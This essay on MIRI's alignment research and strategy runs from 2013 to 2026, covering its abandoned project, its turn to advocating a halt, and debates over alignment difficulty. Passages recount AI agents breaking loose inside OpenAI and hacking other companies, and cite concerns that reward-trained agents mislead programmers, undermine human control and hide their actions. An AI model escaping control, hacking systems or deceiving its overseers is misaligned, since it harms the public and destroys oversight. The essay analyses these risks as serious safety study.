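In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought progress was too slow, given how soon human-level AI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments.

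MIRI was honest to announce this so plainly. But the update gave no technical account of what its researchers had tried, so nobody outside MIRI could help answer Soares's question about the cause. Another team might succeed with the same idea if the execution was at fault, but would have reason to avoid it if the theory was flawed.

### From research to a campaign for a halt

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing up its views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. According to a footnote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Soares had come to believe that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

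Two developments in 2023 changed MIRI's strategy. GPT-4 and its predecessor were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, and later said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

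Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in another footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. A commenter on LessWrong also disagreed, and thought that people might still solve alignment within ten years, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches and many of them shared the same assumptions. That is a good reason not to treat MIRI's failure as proof that the problem is hopeless, but it is weak evidence that anyone will solve it in time.

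In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". Its plans for 2026 centred on communications and on working out how governments could halt the development of superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). In 2026 its writers and analysts started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and in October MIRI updated a memo on China's willingness to cooperate on AI governance.

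The new strategy has attracted money. MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025 fell short of its $6 million target, but an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz's fortune had also largely financed Open Philanthropy, which made four general grants to MIRI while MIRI was mainly a research institute. Each of those grants was smaller than his $10 million gift.

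### The theory since 2020

MIRI's researchers kept publishing some theory alongside the private projects. The institute considered two frameworks its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which don't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its world. Each frame is a table in which the rows are the ways the agent could be, the columns are the ways everything else could be, and the entries are the resulting worlds. The same street gives different tables depending on whether the boundary goes around the driver alone or around the driver and the car.

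Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth, the problem that had limited "Knows What It Knows" learning. Roughly, the reasoner uses a range of probabilities when it cannot justify a single one, and judges each action by the worst case in that range. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. A bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $9 on tails gains an average of 50 cents if the coin is fair but loses $1.40 if heads comes up only 40 per cent of the time, so the reasoner turns it down. The reasoner no longer needs to know the exact probability, but it is still unprotected if the truth lies outside the range.

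Theoretical work continued in 2025, when Demski and colleagues proved results about self-trust and Altair looked for a testable theory of agents. Developers can't yet use either to check a real system.

AI systems now do alignment research too, but the automated researchers that Anthropic described in 2026 were looking for better training methods and had benchmarks to score their attempts. Taylor's account of the 2016 agenda suggests that AI could help with theory when mathematicians can already state the question exactly. For example, a system that proves theorems can work on a question about logical inductors. The sandwich problem is at an earlier stage, and someone first has to find a statement worth proving.

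## What each standard implied about the difficulty of alignment

Between 2013 and 2018, MIRI moved from asking for proofs to asking for formal understanding, and then for clear concepts. Each new standard required weaker evidence than the last, but MIRI's answers to three questions suggest that it had not come to think alignment was easier.

| | Proof (2013) | Formal understanding (2014) | Deconfusion (2018) |
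|---|---|---|---|
| What must people know? | That the AI meets a formal specification, and that the specification is right | Exactly what problem the system solves, and why this system should solve it | What ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" mean, well enough to state the problem |
| How far off was that? | Nobody had a specification, and writing one would take a lot of philosophy | Most of the problems had no solution even with unlimited computing power | Nobody could yet name the problem precisely |
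| What happens without it? | The AI "definitely won't work" | Even extensive testing cannot justify running a smarter-than-human system | People aim enormously powerful systems with concepts too vague for the job |

The answers to the last question changed least. In 2013 MIRI called a self-improving AI "world-critical", and in 2018 Nate Soares still saw smarter-than-human AI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, especially if developers built it with brute-force methods that are hard to interpret.

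### Weaker evidence, more work

How much evidence people need is a separate question from how much work remains. In a 2016 email that Soares later published, Yudkowsky described the stages of solving one problem, how to build an AI that is indifferent to its off switch. First, people have to recognise that the problem is unsolved. Then someone solves it for an AI with unlimited computing power. "Much later", someone finds a version that works with whatever machine-learning methods developers are using by then. Yudkowsky warned that real gains in safety from this last stage might take a long time to arrive.

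Soares thought in 2018 that researchers had not finished even the first stage of work on alignment as a whole. He wrote that precisely naming a problem is half the battle, and that he and his colleagues were confused about how to name this one. Bernhard Riemann, by contrast, stated his hypothesis exactly in 1859, so everyone who tried to prove it knew what would count as success. Proof is the strictest kind of evidence, but a mathematician who lacks only a proof has already stated the problem precisely, which researchers had yet to do for alignment.

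Soares added that alignment might start to seem much easier once someone could name it precisely. The Königsberg bridge problem became easier in this way. The city had seven bridges connecting four pieces of land, and people wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. In 1736 Leonhard Euler saw that only the number of bridges at each piece of land mattered. A walker who passes through a piece of land arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four had an odd number, so the walk was impossible.

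Euler made the Königsberg bridge problem easy, but the answer was not the one people wanted. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproved 167 years after Riemann stated it. A precise statement of the alignment problem might likewise show that it is easy, impossible or very hard. Soares noted that most of his colleagues did not expect solutions nearly as compact as calculus or Maxwell's equations.

Yudkowsky has suggested that a textbook from the future might contain a simple and reliable solution to alignment, but that people will not find it in time. His example of a simple idea that was hard to discover was the rule that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. Researchers took decades to move from a smooth S-shaped curve to a much simpler rule, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

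By 2018 MIRI was also aiming at a more modest target than its early writing suggests. Yudkowsky had once described an AI that would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In a footnote to the 2018 update, Soares explained that he hoped to solve the basic problems of getting AI to perform limited tasks, not everything an independent AI would need to carry out all of humanity's values. MIRI's pessimism therefore did not depend on needing a perfect account of those values.

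The more ambitious target may be closer than it looked. In 2025 Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, imagined choosing between the extrapolated values of the model Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human. He thought the choice would be close, but that he would probably pick Claude. He still did not think that good values in today's AI would settle the matter.

### The disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers

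In his comments on the 2016 reviews, Soares said he was more pessimistic than the funder's advisers about aligning an AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. Neither side expected people to understand the first smarter-than-human systems that well by default. Soares had in mind a change as large as the shift from expert systems to deep learning. He acknowledged that the two sides also disagreed about whether MIRI's approach could cause such a change, and how well MIRI was pursuing it.

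The effects of the two main differences multiply. Suppose that understanding would cut the risk of catastrophe from 90 to 10 per cent, and that a research programme has a one-in-ten chance of supplying that understanding in time. The programme then reduces the risk by 8 percentage points. If the risk without understanding is instead 20 per cent, understanding would again cut it to 10 per cent, and the programme has a one-in-fifty chance, the reduction is only 0.2 percentage points. The first reduction is 40 times the second, although in both cases people will probably not understand the first powerful AI.

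The advisers' doubts about changing the course of AI look justified so far, since developers kept using deep learning. But how hard it is to align the resulting systems remains an open question.

### The failures Soares expected

Soares did not require a proof of safety, and he did not think that every mistake would be fatal. He told Dewey in 2017 that a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working. He said another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it.

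He then said what he would tell a safety-conscious team that asked how its project would probably fail. The team might be unable to make its AI capable enough, or it might easily see that the AI was misaligned but be unable to work out how to fix it in any reasonable time.

This picture is much less dramatic than the 2013 slogan. A team stuck with a visibly misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe only if someone ran the system anyway, perhaps because a rival was catching up or a quick repair had hidden the problem. MIRI also expected some failures to be hard to see. A further reply on its behalf mentioned AI systems that have a reason to mislead their programmers, and measures of success that match the real goal only while the AI is weak.

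Some of the misalignment of 2026 eventually became very visible. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recounted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. This was a year after Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book about the danger. OpenAI did not begin to explain the events publicly until the end of July, and their full seriousness came out only in August. Soares's forecast was about a team that notices misalignment and holds back, so obvious misalignment is much less reassuring when the people responsible are slow to notice it or unwilling to stop.

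### The security mindset

In November 2017, Yudkowsky argued for a demanding standard in two fictional dialogues. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a computer-security professional named Coral explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is much harder to write than software that merely works.

Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time and misbehaves on 10<sup>100</sup> of the roughly 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible inputs. Someone who tried a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in 10<sup>2,000</sup> of finding a bad one. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one. Passing every random test is therefore almost no evidence that the program will withstand someone looking for flaws.

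Many programmers respond with what Coral calls "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. They might encrypt the file of users' passwords and hide the key elsewhere, or even use seven keys in seven places. If a thief had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But if there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that lets the thief read the whole disk, the risk is at least 1 per cent however many keys there are.

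Someone with a "security mindset", a term Coral takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, does not store the passwords at all. The computer runs each password through a hash, a function that is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse, and keeps only the result. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored one. The system's main defence no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

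Yudkowsky gave the example of a conversation about how to stop an AI system from improving itself too far overnight, with no people involved. The other person thought such fast progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that safety should not depend on anyone's guess about how fast the system would improve. The system could measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a certain amount, until a programmer had checked the results. He was asking for a simple explanation of why a system is safe, with as few assumptions as possible, which is much closer to formal understanding than to proof.

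In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones and plans to think about security later. Coral says that extra effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against a project are a million to one, a fivefold improvement leaves them at 200,000 to one. If the project starts with a 15 per cent chance, the same improvement raises it to about 47 per cent. Two people who agree about how much a safety measure improves the odds can therefore disagree about whether it is worth the effort, because they start from different estimates of the project's chances.

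Coral also expects security to add at least two years or 50 per cent to the development time of a new kind of system, whichever is less. If a careless team needs three years, an equally able careful team needs at least four and a half, so it will lose a race unless it has a head start of 18 months. Coral concedes that for products that can't do much damage, it is often better to fix bugs as they show up.

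### Adversaries and accidents

The main objection is that this way of thinking is better suited to defending against adversaries than to preventing accidents. Engineers can protect a bridge from wind with tests and generous safety margins because the wind isn't directed at the bridge's weakest point. Likewise, nobody is trying to make a neural network go wrong while its developers train it.

Yudkowsky anticipated this in his dialogues. When Amber says that the difficulty comes from facing a clever adversary, Coral replies that the "optimization part" matters more, and the second dialogue extends the point to optimisation inside the system. For example, suppose an AI scores a billion plans and picks the one with the highest score, but its scoring rule wildly overrates one plan in a million. A plan chosen at random would almost certainly have a sensible score, but the AI will probably choose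 one of the thousand or so overrated plans, even though nobody is attacking it.

This is a good answer wherever a powerful search optimises for a flawed measure of success, but it does not show how often training produces dangerous behaviour. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) offers some evidence. Christiano writes that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that it had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thinks recent incidents suggest that the possibility is more than theoretical. His view carries particular weight because he had argued that a wide range of less-than-ideal behaviour would still be "good enough".

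There may also be real adversaries. A reader of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* asked whether its optimistic arguments would still hold if someone deliberately rewarded an AI for bad actions.

Other readers questioned the comparison with computer security. One pointed out that PayPal succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, a problem it had not foreseen when it started. Another thought that people notice security failures far more than successes, which makes ordinary precautions look worse than they are. These are fair criticisms of Coral's pessimism about companies like Amber's. But PayPal could improve its defences after losing money to fraud, while Yudkowsky was worried about a system that might leave nobody able to try again. A third reader sensibly argued that the special dangers of AI have to justify the security mindset, which cannot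 itself be used to establish those dangers. The dialogues explain how to work if mistakes are irreversible, but they do not establish that mistakes with AI will be.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees more room for correction. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he is quoted as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. His view resembles Coral's exception for products that can't do much damage, and it is reasonable as long as the models can't either. But Soares has argued that when an AI becomes generally capable, its alignment will not carry over as well as its abilities, and many of the properties that kept it safe will probably break. If so, developers could learn a lot from earlier models and still be unprepared for a generally capable one.

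### From difficulty to a plan

Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult has a reason to work on its foundations, but only if there is time to finish. In the first example above, research with a 10 per cent chance of success reduced the risk by 8 percentage points. If the danger stays the same but the time available shrinks so much that the chance falls to half of 1 per cent, the same research reduces the risk by only 0.4 points. A campaign to stop the AI from being built would then do better even with a 2 per cent chance of success, because it would reduce the risk by 1.8 points.

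MIRI's change of strategy broadly followed this logic. In 2018 Soares thought haste was essential and wanted to hire more researchers. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" in an ostensible April Fool's joke, writing that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He has since summed up his plan to enhance human intelligence first as "back off and augment", and rejected stopping to solve the problem "with a clever theory". In April 2026 he titled an essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

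In *The Problem*, whose writers include Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI predicts catastrophe if superintelligent AI is built with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. As in 2014, the claim is about what happens without enough understanding.

People who work on alignment still disagree about Yudkowsky's view of how hard it is. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, who had previously worked at AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

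MIRI's failure to solve the problem is limited evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Longterm Wiki quotes Christiano's objection that Yudkowsky's confidence rests largely on his own experience, while society has spent very little effort on alignment. Christiano also thought MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. If he is right, MIRI's failure would be unsurprising even on a moderately hard problem. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* wrote that other people do not really have access to the detailed reasons for Yudkowsky's pessimism about every technical approach. The commenter saw this as a practical problem for MIRI, because governments are more likely to agree to a halt if technical experts prefer it to trying to solve alignment.

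Christiano himself has become prominent in warning about AI risk. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, stressing that these numbers were subjective beliefs and not the output of a precise model. On November 10 he told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Six days later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He may not have changed his mind since September, because in terms of odds 4 per cent is closer to 10 than to 1.

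*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He is far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, so the case for slowing down does not depend on believing that humans cannot solve alignment, since a 10 per cent chance of losing control within a year is enough to justify it.

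He hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while rapidly improving themselves. People would then have less to discover, but they would still have to decide whether to trust the solution, with very little time to check it.
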